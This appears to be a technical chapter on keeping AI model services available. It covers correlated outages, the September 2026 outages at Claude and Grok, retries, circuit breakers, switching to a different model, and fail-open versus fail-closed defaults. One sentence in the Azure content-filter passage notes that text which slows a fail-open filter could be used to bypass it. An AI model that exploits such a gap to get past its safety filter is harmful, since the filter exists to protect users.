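Suppose the insurer has two services, each with 99.5% availability. If their faults are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%. That is about 13 minutes of downtime a year, compared with 43.8 hours for one service.

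Now suppose that a share β of each service's downtime has a common cause. If u is the share of time that each service is down, the two are down together for approximately this share of the time:

joint downtime = βu + ((1 − β)u)²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate faults that happen to overlap.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both services down, per year |
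|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |

If even 1% of each service's downtime comes from a shared cause, the time both are down triples. At 10%, the backup still saves the insurer about 39 of its 44 hours of downtime, but the remaining downtime is 21 times the figure calculated for independent services.

Adding a third service would barely reduce the time when every service is down if the same common cause affects it too. All three would still be down together for 4.4 hours a year, compared with about four seconds if they were independent. The insurer would do better to replace one of its two services with one that doesn't share the fault.

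Ranganathan and colleagues' data give a very rough estimate of β for two endpoints at one company. Six of the 156 incidents, or 3.8%, affected more than one endpoint. If 3.8% of downtime had a common cause, the joint downtime would be about 1.9 hours a year. The true figure could be higher, since wider faults may take longer to repair, or lower, since a fault that affects several endpoints may not affect the insurer's backup.

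Outages can also overlap more than expected without any shared fault, because they may cluster at busy times of day. If two otherwise independent services had all their downtime within the same ten hours of the day, they would be down together for about 32 minutes a year instead of 13.

### Three services fail on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within about 90 minutes. The table gives the approximate times, in Pacific time, and the causes the companies named.

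| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | "An infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., then a second period of errors | A routing error |

The causes come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and most of the timings come from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. ITPro puts the end of OpenAI's second period of errors at 9:15 a.m., but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) puts it at 9:55.

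People first suspected a cloud or network company that all three might use. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime on their clouds.

A link between Claude and Grok is much more likely. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to Grok's users and to unnamed "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, and ITPro reported in May that the deal covered all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre called Colossus 1. The two outages also began within minutes of each other.

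A later report strengthens the case. In *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese-language article that draws on reporting by The Information, 杨 wrote that construction work had accidentally affected a power line to the Memphis site and that SpaceX had acknowledged knock-on effects for customers including Anthropic and Google. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic's own explanation did not mention Memphis. Anthropic also uses other companies' data centres, so a power failure in Memphis may not explain every error that Claude's users saw.

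The same article cites people familiar with the company's first two data centres, who said the sites opened with a fraction of the spare equipment that large cloud companies install. A single fault could therefore stop a whole cluster of processors. SpaceX's new managers are adding backup power and cooling and requiring more tests before a site opens, which will probably slow expansion.

The evidence for a link to ChatGPT is much weaker. OpenAI named a different cause, and its trouble started more than an hour after the other two. The timing could reasonably be a coincidence. If OpenAI had one noticeable incident a week, at random times, the chance of one starting during Grok's three and a half hours of trouble would be about 2%. OpenAI had four incidents in one week of July, and at that rate the chance would be about 8%.

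An insurer with Claude as its main service and Grok as its backup would have had trouble with both at once for about two and three quarter hours. That is more than twelve times the 13 minutes a year expected if the two services failed independently, although the outages did not stop every request. Cursor, a coding tool, had problems that day even though it uses models from more than one company. It blamed them on the trouble at Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

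Google's Gemini might have been a better backup. Reports of problems with it rose on Downdetector, which collects user complaints, but Google confirmed only a partial fault affecting new access keys for developers.

Such complaints are a poor guide to which service has failed. Early on 1 December 2026, OpenAI had a fault that affected only the pages and tools where customers check their usage. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that more than 80% of the complaints on Downdetector at the time were about ChatGPT, which was working. An operator that switched services whenever complaints rose would sometimes switch away from one that was working.

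### When users move to a rival

ITPro reports that some people on X suggested a domino effect on 3 September, in which Claude and Grok went down and their users may have then overloaded ChatGPT. The order of events fits, but no one has published a measurement of such a surge. A surge might have contributed to OpenAI's second period of errors, for which the early reports give no cause.

Traffic shifting from a failed service could plausibly overload another, whether or not that happened that day. Suppose service A normally handles 100,000 requests a minute and its smaller rival B handles 50,000, using 75% of its capacity. B can take on about 17,000 more requests a minute, so it will be overloaded if more than a sixth of A's traffic moves to it.

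Both services could fail together in this way even if they had separate data centres, networks and software. The failures are linked by demand, so an operator won't find the link by comparing the two companies' equipment.

Overload causes outages. About 29% of the inference engine failures that Ranganathan and colleagues studied came from exhausted resources, and Anthropic has blamed some of its outages on demand that exceeded its computing capacity, according to The Free Press Journal. Nobody has publicly shown how often the extra demand comes from a rival's failure.

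A service can protect itself by rejecting requests it has no capacity for. The insurer's backup may then be up but still reject many of the insurer's requests with a 429 code.

### Finding out what a backup shares

Each kind of backup protects against some of these faults and shares others:

| Backup | Faults it would probably survive | Faults it would probably share |
|---|---|---|
| Another server in the same region | A crashed engine or a worn-out processor | Loss of the region's network |
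| Another region at the same company | The maintenance of 19 July 2026 | The configuration update of 25 July 2026, or the monitoring software of December 2024 |
| Another model from the same company | A fault in one model's deployment | The Claude outages of 24 August and 3 September 2026, which affected several models |
| Another company's model | A bad configuration or failed login system at the first company | Loss of a data centre that both use, or a surge of users |
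| A model on the operator's own machines | Any outage at an AI company | Loss of power or network at the operator's own site |

In the Microsoft data, 96% of severe incidents affected a single endpoint. The Claude outages make it seem more common for several models to fail together, because the outages that reach the news are mostly large. However, the Microsoft figures understate how much large outages matter, since they count every severe incident equally.

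An operator can also use past outages to calculate the share of the main service's downtime during which the backup was down too. For two services with 99.5% availability, that share would be about 0.5% if they failed independently and about 10% if a tenth of their downtime had a common cause.

A year of records is usually too little to show how often a backup goes down with the main service. Suppose the main service had 20 outages and the backup was down during one of them. The observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%.

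The operator therefore has to ask what each service depends on, including its data centres, cloud companies, network providers and login systems. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers should map these dependencies down to the underlying infrastructure, and that suppliers need to disclose more for this to work. The map also needs regular updates. One from January 2026 would not include Anthropic's lease in Memphis, which the company signed later that year.

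## Moving traffic to a backup

Even a backup that shares no faults with the primary, the service normally used, helps only if requests reach it in time. Software has to detect the failure, stop waiting for a response, send the request to the backup and later move traffic back to the primary. A badly designed step can make the outage longer. A gateway, a program between the operator's software and the model services, often does this work.

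### Detecting the failure

A gateway can detect a failure by counting errors among real requests, but then customers experience the failure first. It can also send its own requests, such as health checks and test prompts. A health check tests only whether a server replies. A test prompt has a known answer, so the gateway can also detect a model that replies with nonsense.

The gateway switches to the backup sooner if it tests more often or requires fewer failures in a row. If it sends one test prompt a minute and switches after three failures in a row, about 50 of the insurer's claims will arrive before it acts. Switching after one failure is faster, but a single network error could then move all the traffic unnecessarily.

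Slowness is harder to judge with a language model than with most web services, because long answers take longer to write. The gateway can measure the time to first token, which is the delay before the reply begins, instead of the total response time. Ranganathan and colleagues measured replies at Microsoft in June 2025 and found that three quarters began within 0.27 seconds, while finishing took up to 0.91 seconds. If a service usually starts replying within a second but has sent nothing after ten, it probably has a problem. Models that reason before they write need a longer time limit.

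### How long to wait

A timeout is the longest that a program will wait for a reply. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a simple way to choose one. The operator decides what share of normal requests can acceptably time out, such as 0.1%, and sets the timeout so that the other 99.9% finish within it. If the timeout is much shorter, a slight slowdown could make most requests time out and start again.

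Long timeouts can also turn a small fault into a large one. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a group of servers with 1,000 slots, each of which handles one request at a time. The servers receive 1,000 requests a second and finish each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 slots are normally in use. If 5% of requests start to hang and the timeout is 100 seconds, the hanging requests alone would need 5,000 slots, and about 80% of all requests would fail. With a one-second timeout, they would need only 50 slots, and the other 95% of requests would go through normally.

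The timeout must also leave time for the backup. If a customer's page waits 60 seconds and the gateway gives the primary all 60, the backup's answer will arrive too late. Google recommends passing the remaining time with each request, so that every later service can stop when that time runs out.

### Retries and how they multiply

Many failures are brief, so the simplest remedy is to resend the request. This works for a temporary server fault but not for a malformed request, which fails every time. Login errors are different because a second host may have its own login system. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, therefore sends requests that fail with a login or permission error to a second host, according to Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up*.

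Retries become dangerous when several layers of software make them independently. Suppose the insurer's agent program, its gateway and the software library that calls the model each make up to three attempts. If the model is down, each of the agent's three attempts leads to three by the gateway, and each of those leads to three by the library, so one request becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the model.

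The multiplication hardly shows until the service is in serious trouble. If each attempt fails independently, the average load is:

| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts per original request |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

A test under normal conditions would therefore miss the problem. AWS points out that five layers can produce up to 243 attempts. In Google's example, three layers that each make up to four attempts (the initial try and three retries) can produce up to 64.

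The usual advice is to retry in only one layer. This is harder with an agent because the model may call a failed tool again even without retry code. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends a limit of two or three retries per operation across the whole system, and describes an agent that used up its user's allowance on retries that could not succeed.

Operators can also cap the total number of retries. Google suggests a budget for each running program, such as 60 retries a minute, after which the program doesn't retry further failures. AWS's client software has a similar quota, which AWS's *Retry behavior* lists among the default settings.

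With exponential backoff, the wait between retries roughly doubles after each failure, which gives the service time to recover. Jitter adds a random amount to each wait so that requests that failed together do not all retry at the same time.

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated the failure of a primary during 100 simultaneous conversations. One backup was a Google Gemini account limited to 15 requests a minute. Each rejected request was retried after exactly two seconds, producing as many as 3,000 attempts a minute. The backup stayed locked, and eventually the gateway crashed too.

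They then used this formula, where a is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on:

wait in seconds = the smaller of 30 and (2^a + a random number between 0 and 1)

Pandey and Singh credit the formula with ending the problem, but they also dropped Gemini from the final test. Backoff doesn't add capacity, so 100 requests still take nearly seven minutes on an account limited to 15 requests a minute. The insurer's 17 claims a minute would exceed that limit even in a normal hour.

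### When overload outlasts its cause

Retries can keep a service overloaded after the original problem is gone, which engineers call metastable failure. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Each request times out after 9 seconds, and the sender retries up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returns to 9.5. The server had handled that load without trouble before, but its queue is still full 600 seconds later.

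This happens because a queue of 100 requests takes ten seconds to clear, but the senders wait only nine. The server keeps processing requests that their senders have abandoned, while the retries join the back of the queue. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, points out that such a system can look busy and healthy if judged by the number of requests it completes, even though none of the work is useful.

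Returning to the normal load may therefore not be enough. In the simulation, cutting arrivals to 8 a second let the queue drain. If servers have crashed, the load may have to fall much further. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy at any moment, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the rest can recover.

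Metastable failures are a common cause of large outages. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 cases at 11 organisations, including at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 cases, and engineers reduced the load directly in over 55%. These shares are rough because the researchers relied mostly on public reports of serious outages and often inferred the cause from a short description.

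Failover can start a retry storm, since it sends all of the primary's traffic to the backup at once. The backup's operator can limit retries and also serve new requests before retries. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) modelled a similar retry storm in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* and found that serving requests in this order can prevent it without the longer waits that backoff causes.

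### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing. It has three states, which Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, describes:

1. **Closed.** Requests go to the primary as usual, and the breaker counts failures.
2. **Open.** Once failures pass a set limit, the breaker stops all calls to the primary. A gateway with a backup sends them there.
3. **Half-open.** After a set time, the breaker lets a trial request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again.

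Agentforce's circuit breaker opens when at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within 60 seconds, and it stays open for 20 minutes. A percentage alone works for a company with heavy traffic. The insurer's rule also needs a minimum number of failures, because at night it may receive only two claims in a minute, and a single failure would be a 50% failure rate.

Some engineers distrust circuit breakers. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) describes a database that splits customers' records across servers by name. If one server is overloaded, a breaker for the whole database must either cut off every customer or do nothing. AWS says that breakers create a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can slow recovery, and it prefers to limit retries.

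A backup weakens Brooker's objection, because an open breaker then sends healthy requests to the backup instead of refusing them, though the answers may be worse. The insurer can limit how many healthy requests are moved by giving each endpoint its own breaker. This design suits the Microsoft incidents, nearly all of which affected a single endpoint.

### Slow replies and excess requests

When the primary is slow but still working, a gateway can send the same request to a second service after a short delay, use whichever reply comes first and cancel the other. Google calls these hedged requests, and Agentforce uses them too. If 5% of replies normally take longer than the delay, hedging adds about 5% to the number of requests. But if a general slowdown makes every reply late, hedging doubles the load on services that are already slow. Operators should therefore cap the share of requests they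 duplicate. They should also duplicate only requests to generate an answer, never actions such as payments.

A backup that receives more requests than it can handle needs to shed load, which means rejecting some requests before doing much work on them so that it can finish the others. It can drop background jobs before it drops requests from waiting customers. It can also serve the newest requests first, since the people behind the oldest ones may have left.

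### Returning to the primary

A primary that has just restarted is often slower than usual. Google recommends raising its load gradually, partly because its caches start empty and every early request takes more work to serve.

One successful trial is weak evidence of recovery. According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, a half-open breaker can require a set number of consecutive successes before closing and reopen after any failure. If the primary still fails 20% of requests, it has a 33% chance of passing five trials in a row and about a 1% chance of passing 20. For a language model, the trials should include test prompts.

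If traffic switches too easily in both directions, it can move back and forth between the primary and the backup while the primary is only partly working. Salesforce gives this problem as a reason for using a circuit breaker. However, a fixed wait before switching back keeps traffic on the backup for a while after a short fault has passed.

### When the backup is a different model

These mechanisms come from ordinary web services, where the backup usually runs the same program. A language model's backup may be another company's model, which protects against more faults but behaves differently from the primary.

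Some of the differences are technical. To switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, Pandey and Singh's gateway has to move the system prompt to another part of the request and relabel the messages. Tool descriptions may need similar changes, and the new model may call a tool with different arguments or at a different point. It may also refuse requests that the first model accepted, such as a claim that describes a violent assault. Models can disagree widely about what is harmful, as the content moderation models in Hu's tests did.

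A backup that takes over mid-conversation also has to continue from another model's answers. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with nine models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They had one model write every turn of a conversation except the last and another write the last, then compared the result with conversations the second model had written alone.

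In one test, each turn added rules about format or wording, and the final answer had to satisfy them all. Switching models mid-conversation changed the success rate by between −8 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5 nano, and +13, when GPT-5 nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 model pairs, and chance alone would produce about four. In a second test, which asked questions about a passage, the change was significant for 16 pairs, even though the models could always check the passage.

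A backup's ordinary test score can therefore be misleading. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying old conversations through the backup before relying on it, recording which model wrote each turn, and watching the first turns after a switch.

The backup also needs the conversation history. Pandey and Singh tested whether a model could recall a fact, such as a name or a date, that the user had mentioned before the switch. It did so in 744 of 750 cases when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, and in none when the gateway forwarded only the last message, which was inevitable because that message did not contain the fact. The paper presents forwarding only the last message as the industry's standard method, but it also says that existing gateways resend the same request, which in the usual chat format already contains the whole conversation. The comparison therefore gives little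 idea of how often real gateways lose history.

An early version of the researchers' test software accidentally mixed up the histories of different conversations. It worked almost perfectly with five conversations at once, but with 100, the backup had the right context only about 28% of the time. In a real service, the same fault could show one customer another customer's claim, and a test with light traffic would not reveal it.

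Spare capacity also has to be in place before a failure. Two services that share traffic equally can cover for each other only if each normally runs at no more than half its capacity. With three, each can run at up to two thirds, and the other two can still carry the load if one fails. For a rented model, the account's rate limit has to cover the operator's full traffic. Even that may not help if an outage at a competing provider has sent too many other customers to the same service.

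### A threshold for each model

A confidence threshold is specific to the model whose scores were used to set it, as the authorship questions showed. Each backup model therefore needs its own threshold, even if it is a compressed copy of the primary.

Suppose the insurer's backup is right on 90% of claims, like the primary, but is more confident:

| | Accepted | Errors among them | Sent to reviewers |
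|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, threshold 0.80 | 7,000 | 140 (2%) | 3,000 |
| Backup, threshold 0.80 | 8,500 | 510 (6%) | 1,500 |
| Backup, threshold 0.95 | 5,500 | 110 (2%) | 4,500 |

If the insurer keeps the old threshold, unreviewed errors more than triple, but the reviewers have less to do than usual, so the day may appear to be going well. The higher threshold restores the 2% error rate but refers 4,500 claims to reviewers who can handle 3,200, which creates the same backlog as the storm did. A failover plan therefore has to account for how many claims the reviewers can handle.

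The insurer can find the new threshold without much extra labelling. The right decision on a claim doesn't depend on which model processes it, so the insurer can run the backup on old claims that reviewers have already decided or audited. Over 20 working days, random audits of 70 accepted claims a day would supply 1,400 labels for claims that normally go unchecked, and the referred claims would supply another 60,000. Each audited claim has to be weighted to represent 100 accepted ones. Labels can't be reused this way for letters or other free text, where someone has to judge each model's output separately.

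Some confidence scores, such as those from a probe, cannot be computed for a closed backup model. The operator then needs a different kind of score as well as a new threshold.

### Agents stopped in the middle of a task

An agent may have already acted before it was interrupted. Suppose the insurer's agent sends a £400 payment and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The timeout does not show whether the payment went through. If the backup restarts the task, it may send the customer a second £400.

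The remedy is to make the operation idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. It works like this:

1. Before the action, ordinary software saves the exact request with a unique key, such as the claim number and the step.
2. The software sends the request and the key to the payment service.
3. The payment service carries out the request and stores the key with the result.
4. If the task stops, the backup's software looks for saved requests without a result and resends them with the same keys.
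5. If the payment service has seen a key before, it returns the old result and does not pay again.

The software should resend the saved request rather than a new one written by the backup, because the backup might calculate £410 where the primary had calculated £400. Amazon's services reject a request that reuses a key with different details, according to *Key insights from Amazon Builder Library* (2021), an engineer's summary of the company's articles. This rejection is useful because it shows a person that the two models disagreed.

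When a system doesn't accept keys, the software can check whether the action has already happened, for example by searching the payment records. If the check is inconclusive, the software should stop and pass the task to a person.

The saved history can also change how the next model works. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through series of linked tasks in shopping, travel planning and web search. The new model tended to copy the habits of the old one, such as how it worded searches and whether it checked its work. The table gives the average share of the remaining tasks that the new model completed:

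| Switch | With the full history | With summaries of earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B to the smaller Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B to the larger Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7% | 29.9% |

The smaller model did better with the larger one's example, and the larger model did worse with the smaller one's. Part of the effect came from the earlier model's mistakes or successes, but the pattern held when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier results.

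For an operator with a weaker backup, this suggests passing the full history to the backup when the primary fails, and summarising the backup's part when the primary returns. Even with summaries, the larger model did worse than when it did every task itself. Choi and colleagues used only open models and switched models between tasks rather than during one, so the best method for a sudden failure may differ.

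### The case against fallback

AWS almost never uses fallback in its own services. Its essay on the subject, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, makes this argument:

1. A fallback runs only in rare emergencies. Engineers find these hard to reproduce, so bugs can stay hidden for years.
2. The fallback can fail too, so it improves the odds without guaranteeing an answer.
3. It is normally worse in some way than the usual method, or the operator would use it all the time.
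4. It puts sudden and unfamiliar load on other systems, which can spread the failure.
5. Engineers therefore usually gain more by making the normal method reliable.

The essay's evidence is one detailed case, the shipping-speed outage of about 2001, and the company's long experience. The essay gives no count of the fallbacks that worked. Using another company's model as a backup is between fallback and failover, because that model does the same job in a different way. Most of the essay's argument applies to such a backup if it rarely runs.

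Other engineers support the first premise. Google warns that code often doesn't work if it is never run. In *Analyzing metastable failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues say that testing alone cannot feasibly find where a system is vulnerable to these failures, because there are too many combinations of settings and conditions to try.

The essay's solution is to run both methods all the time and treat their results as equally valid, which turns fallback into failover. The insurer could send 5% of its claims, or 500 a day, to the backup. This would reveal broken tools, expired passwords and unexpected refusals within a day or so, and provide fresh data for the backup's threshold. The drawback is that those claims would get the weaker model's answers.

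Sending the backup a steady 5% of traffic doesn't show what happens when its traffic suddenly rises twentyfold, so the operator also has to rehearse a failure. Google suggests trying failures on a small part of the live system, with spare capacity ready in case the protections don't work. The insurer could switch a quarter of its claims to the backup in a quiet hour, then all of them, and also practise switching back.

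A backup can be less reliable than the primary and still help, provided it fails at different times. Gabrielson's third premise leaves this out when it questions why Amazon bothered with a cache if querying the database directly was more reliable. Suppose the primary is available 99.5% of the time and the backup only 95%. If their faults are independent, both are down at the same time for about 2.2 hours a year, compared with 43.8 hours for the primary alone.

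The fourth premise is harder to answer. The insurer's reviewers are a shared resource, as Amazon's database was in 2001. A backup that referred 4,500 claims a day to them would delay all their other work. Capping the number of claims the backup may refer prevents this, but some claims then have to wait.

The advice to improve the primary suits Amazon, which runs its own services, better than it suits most users of AI. An insurer can't make OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers more reliable, but it can remove some of its own points of failure. AWS does this by sending login credentials to its servers hours before they need them, so a short fault in the login system has no effect. For the model itself, a backup that runs every day seems the better choice, and Gabrielson's argument is a good reason not to trust a backup that runs less often.

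### How well failover has worked

The available figures on how much downtime failover prevents for language models come from companies that sell AI services. Salesforce says its failover design gives Agentforce 99.99% availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a year. It also says language models go down at least once or twice a quarter. With eight outages a year, Agentforce could be down for more than six minutes each time and still reach 99.99%, so the claim is plausible. But Salesforce does not explain how it measured availability or give a figure for the system without failover.

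Switching to a backup was also easy in Agentforce's design at the time, because the backup for an OpenAI model was the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Using the same model avoids most differences in behaviour but does not protect against a fault in the model itself.

Ranganathan and colleagues give one example in which moving traffic to another region or endpoint raised the share of successful requests and shortened repair time. They could not publish the underlying data, and one chosen example is weak evidence of the average effect. Pandey and Singh, who work for the commercial gateway provider Metriqual, measured conversation memory during simulated faults, not downtime. Khraishi and colleagues, from the bank NatWest and University College London, have no gateway to sell, but they studied the quality of answers after a switch and did not measure whether answers arrived.

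An operator can collect better evidence from its own drills and outages by recording how long each switch took, how many requests failed before the switch, and how many of the backup's answers were wrong. The time to switch can matter more than the backup's reliability. If a primary fails 20 times a year and the gateway takes three minutes to switch, customers lose an hour of service a year even if the backup never fails.

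## What to do when no backup is left

Sometimes a gateway has nothing to switch to, because the backup is also down or the failed part never had one. The system then does what its designers chose in advance, or whatever the code happens to do if they chose nothing.

### Ways to fail

Like the insurer's scorer, any check that breaks down must either fail open and let requests through, or fail closed and block them. These terms can be confusing because an open circuit breaker blocks traffic, just as an open electrical circuit carries no current. Which choice is safer depends on what the check protects. For example, a fire exit should unlock in a power cut, while a bank vault should stay locked.

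A fail-safe system reaches a harmless state after a fault. A lift does this with brakes that grip unless electricity holds them off. This works only if a harmless state exists. An aircraft in flight has none, so its controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working through the fault at least until the aircraft lands. That takes spare parts that don't share the fault, which the builder has to install before anything breaks. Another approach is graceful degradation, which means offering less than usual in a way that users can predict, such as showing customers their old claims but accepting no new ones.

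Some products let customers choose what happens. When the web filter from LANCOM Systems cannot reach the server that rates websites, it can either allow all browsing or block the web entirely. It blocks by default. Securly, which filters the web for schools, reduced its service during a two-hour fault in October 2025. It switched one cluster of servers to a mode that still met US rules on protecting children online but limited access to the staff dashboard, according to IsDown's *USEast Filter* (2025).

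### Four cases

The right default depends on how much harm unchecked actions and inaction would each cause per hour, and both amounts can change during an outage. The table lists a reasonable default for each of four systems.

| | Harm of acting unchecked | Harm of not acting | First minutes | After several hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud check on online orders | Stolen goods | Lost sales | Accept orders | Accept orders but hold the goods |
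| Safety filter on a chatbot | Harmful replies | No reply, perhaps to someone in distress | Show a fixed message | Give prepared answers on a few topics |
| Hospital alarm | Staff take silence for good news | Nobody notices a patient getting worse | Warn staff, who check patients in person | Bring in extra staff or move the sickest patients |
| Driverless car | A collision | A blocked road | Drive to a safe place and stop | Send someone to collect the car |

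Suppose an online shop takes 1,000 orders an hour and makes £10 on each. Its fraud check normally stops four orders an hour that would cost it £200 each. Failing open costs £800 an hour, while failing closed costs about £10,000 if the customers go elsewhere. Failing open remains cheaper until fraud reaches 50 such orders an hour. If fraudsters noticed the gap and their orders doubled every hour, they would reach that level in less than four hours. The shop can avoid most of both losses by accepting every order but shipping nothing until the check works again, though this does not suit downloads or gift cards. The insurer can fail closed for longer, since most windscreen claims can wait until the afternoon.

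A chatbot's safety filter is usually a second layer of protection, behind the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Suppose the filter normally blocks one reply in 10,000 and the chatbot sends 100,000 replies an hour. If the filter goes down for an hour, sending replies unfiltered (failing open) would let through ten harmful ones, while sending none (failing closed) would leave 100,000 messages unanswered. The better choice depends on who is using the chatbot. An hour's outage does little harm to users of a recipe assistant, but a companion app that fails closed may show an error page to someone who has just mentioned suicide. The app's error message should therefore include a crisis line, which can be displayed without the model or the filter.

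Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without it, and the response includes an error message indicating that the content was not filtered. The response also has the code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the code would show the unfiltered text to the user. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older version of the page, advises developers to check for the error. A developer who prefers to fail closed can withhold every reply that has one. If the filter fails open, someone who found text that reliably slowed it could also use that text to bypass it deliberately.

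The terms "open" and "closed" hardly fit a hospital alarm, because patients still need monitoring when the system fails. Suppose an AI system monitors vital signs on a ward and warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. If it fails silently, nurses will assume that all is well, and if it sounds every alarm at once, they will soon ignore it. It needs a separate signal for "not monitoring", preferably from a simple device that goes off when the main system stops sending messages. Nurses can then check patients in person. Checking 30 patients for five minutes each takes two and a half hours of nursing time, so hourly rounds would take up all the time of two and a half nurses. A ward might manage that for an hour, but not overnight without more staff.

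A driverless car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 30 metres every second. If its main computer fails on a motorway, stopping in the lane could cause a collision. The car needs a separate system with enough sensing, steering and braking to reach the hard shoulder, so it must keep driving (fail-operational) for perhaps half a minute before it can stop safely (fail-safe). A car that stays stopped in the road can also become a hazard. During the San Francisco blackout, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance.

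### When to change the default

Nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last. If waiting costs the same every hour and the alternative costs a fixed sum, the operator can wait until the cost of waiting reaches that sum, then switch. The total cost is then at most twice what the operator would have paid if they had known the length of the outage in advance.

Suppose a stopped claims system costs the insurer £500 an hour, and calling in a temporary team costs £2,000 and ends the losses. If the insurer waits until its losses equal the cost of the team, it calls the team after four hours. If the system recovers after three, the insurer has lost £1,500, and no other plan would have been cheaper. If the outage lasts all day, the insurer has paid £4,000, twice what it would have paid by calling the team at once. Setting the time limit in advance also keeps managers from waiting hour after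 hour because a repair always seems close.

### The Cloudflare outage

In Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, one fault produced two kinds of failure. The company gives each request to its customers' websites a bot score. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, the scale runs from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Website owners write rules that block or allow visitors based on the score.

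Cloudflare (2025) describes the fault as follows:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. A query that had returned one copy of certain records began to return duplicates.
2. That query built a file listing the features, or traits of a request, that the bot-detection model uses. The file normally listed about 60 features and now listed more than 200.
3. The software that handles traffic had a limit of 200, and its programmers had not provided for a file that exceeded it.
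4. Cloudflare's systems sent the file to machines across its network. On the newer version of the software, requests failed with errors. On the older version, they went through, but every one received a bot score of zero.

Errors began at about 11:20, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, roughly three hours later. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month afterwards, gives a shorter duration of about two hours and ten minutes. The outside monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025) also found that the errors arose when the bot-detection feature tried to assess a request.

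Diagnosis took longer because the fault was intermittent. The system rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers had the new permissions, so good files alternated with bad ones. Engineers suspected an attack. At 13:05 they reduced the damage by moving two internal services to an older version of the software, which had the same fault but failed less severely.

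The newer software in effect failed closed, although nobody had chosen that. This was a poor default for an optional check on a public website, because letting in some extra bots for three hours would usually have done a site less harm than blocking every visitor.

### A missing score is not a low score

On the older software, the result depended on how each customer had written its rules. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, updated in April 2026, suggests several, and they treat a zero differently:

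| Rule | Effect on a visitor with a score of zero |
|---|---|
| Block scores below 30 | Blocks the visitor |
| Block scores of exactly 1 | Lets the visitor in |
| Challenge scores from 2 to 29 | Lets the visitor in without a challenge |

All three rules either treat a score of 1 to 29 as suspicious or ignore it. A customer could reasonably have picked any of them without thinking about outages, but the first fails closed and the other two fail open. Cloudflare's *Get started with Bot Management for Enterprise* recommended that most customers block or challenge scores below 30. According to Cloudflare, customers with blocking rules would have turned away large numbers of real people.

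Cloudflare's documentation now defines a score of zero as "not computed" and warns that it does not show a request to be safe or human. But zero is still less than 1, so a rule that uses "less than" treats an unscored visitor as more suspicious than one that is certainly a bot. Some affected customers could not correct their rules because the login page for Cloudflare's dashboard used another of the company's bot checks, which had also failed. Most people who were not already logged in were locked out.

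The insurer could make the same mistake. If its scorer failed and the software recorded a confidence score of 0, all 1,000 claims an hour would go to reviewers who can handle 320. If the software recorded 1, every claim would go through unchecked. Filling in the recent average, say 0.90, would also let every claim through, and the monitoring screens would look normal. Any new threshold later set from those records would be based on invented scores.

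The remedy for a missing score is to store the score's status separately from its value, with entries such as "computed", "timed out" and "scorer unavailable", and to write an explicit rule for each. An empty field isn't enough because in SQL, the database language, comparing an empty value with a number gives neither true nor false. A program that pays claims scored at least 0.80 and refers those scored below 0.80 would do neither for a claim with an empty score, leaving it unprocessed.

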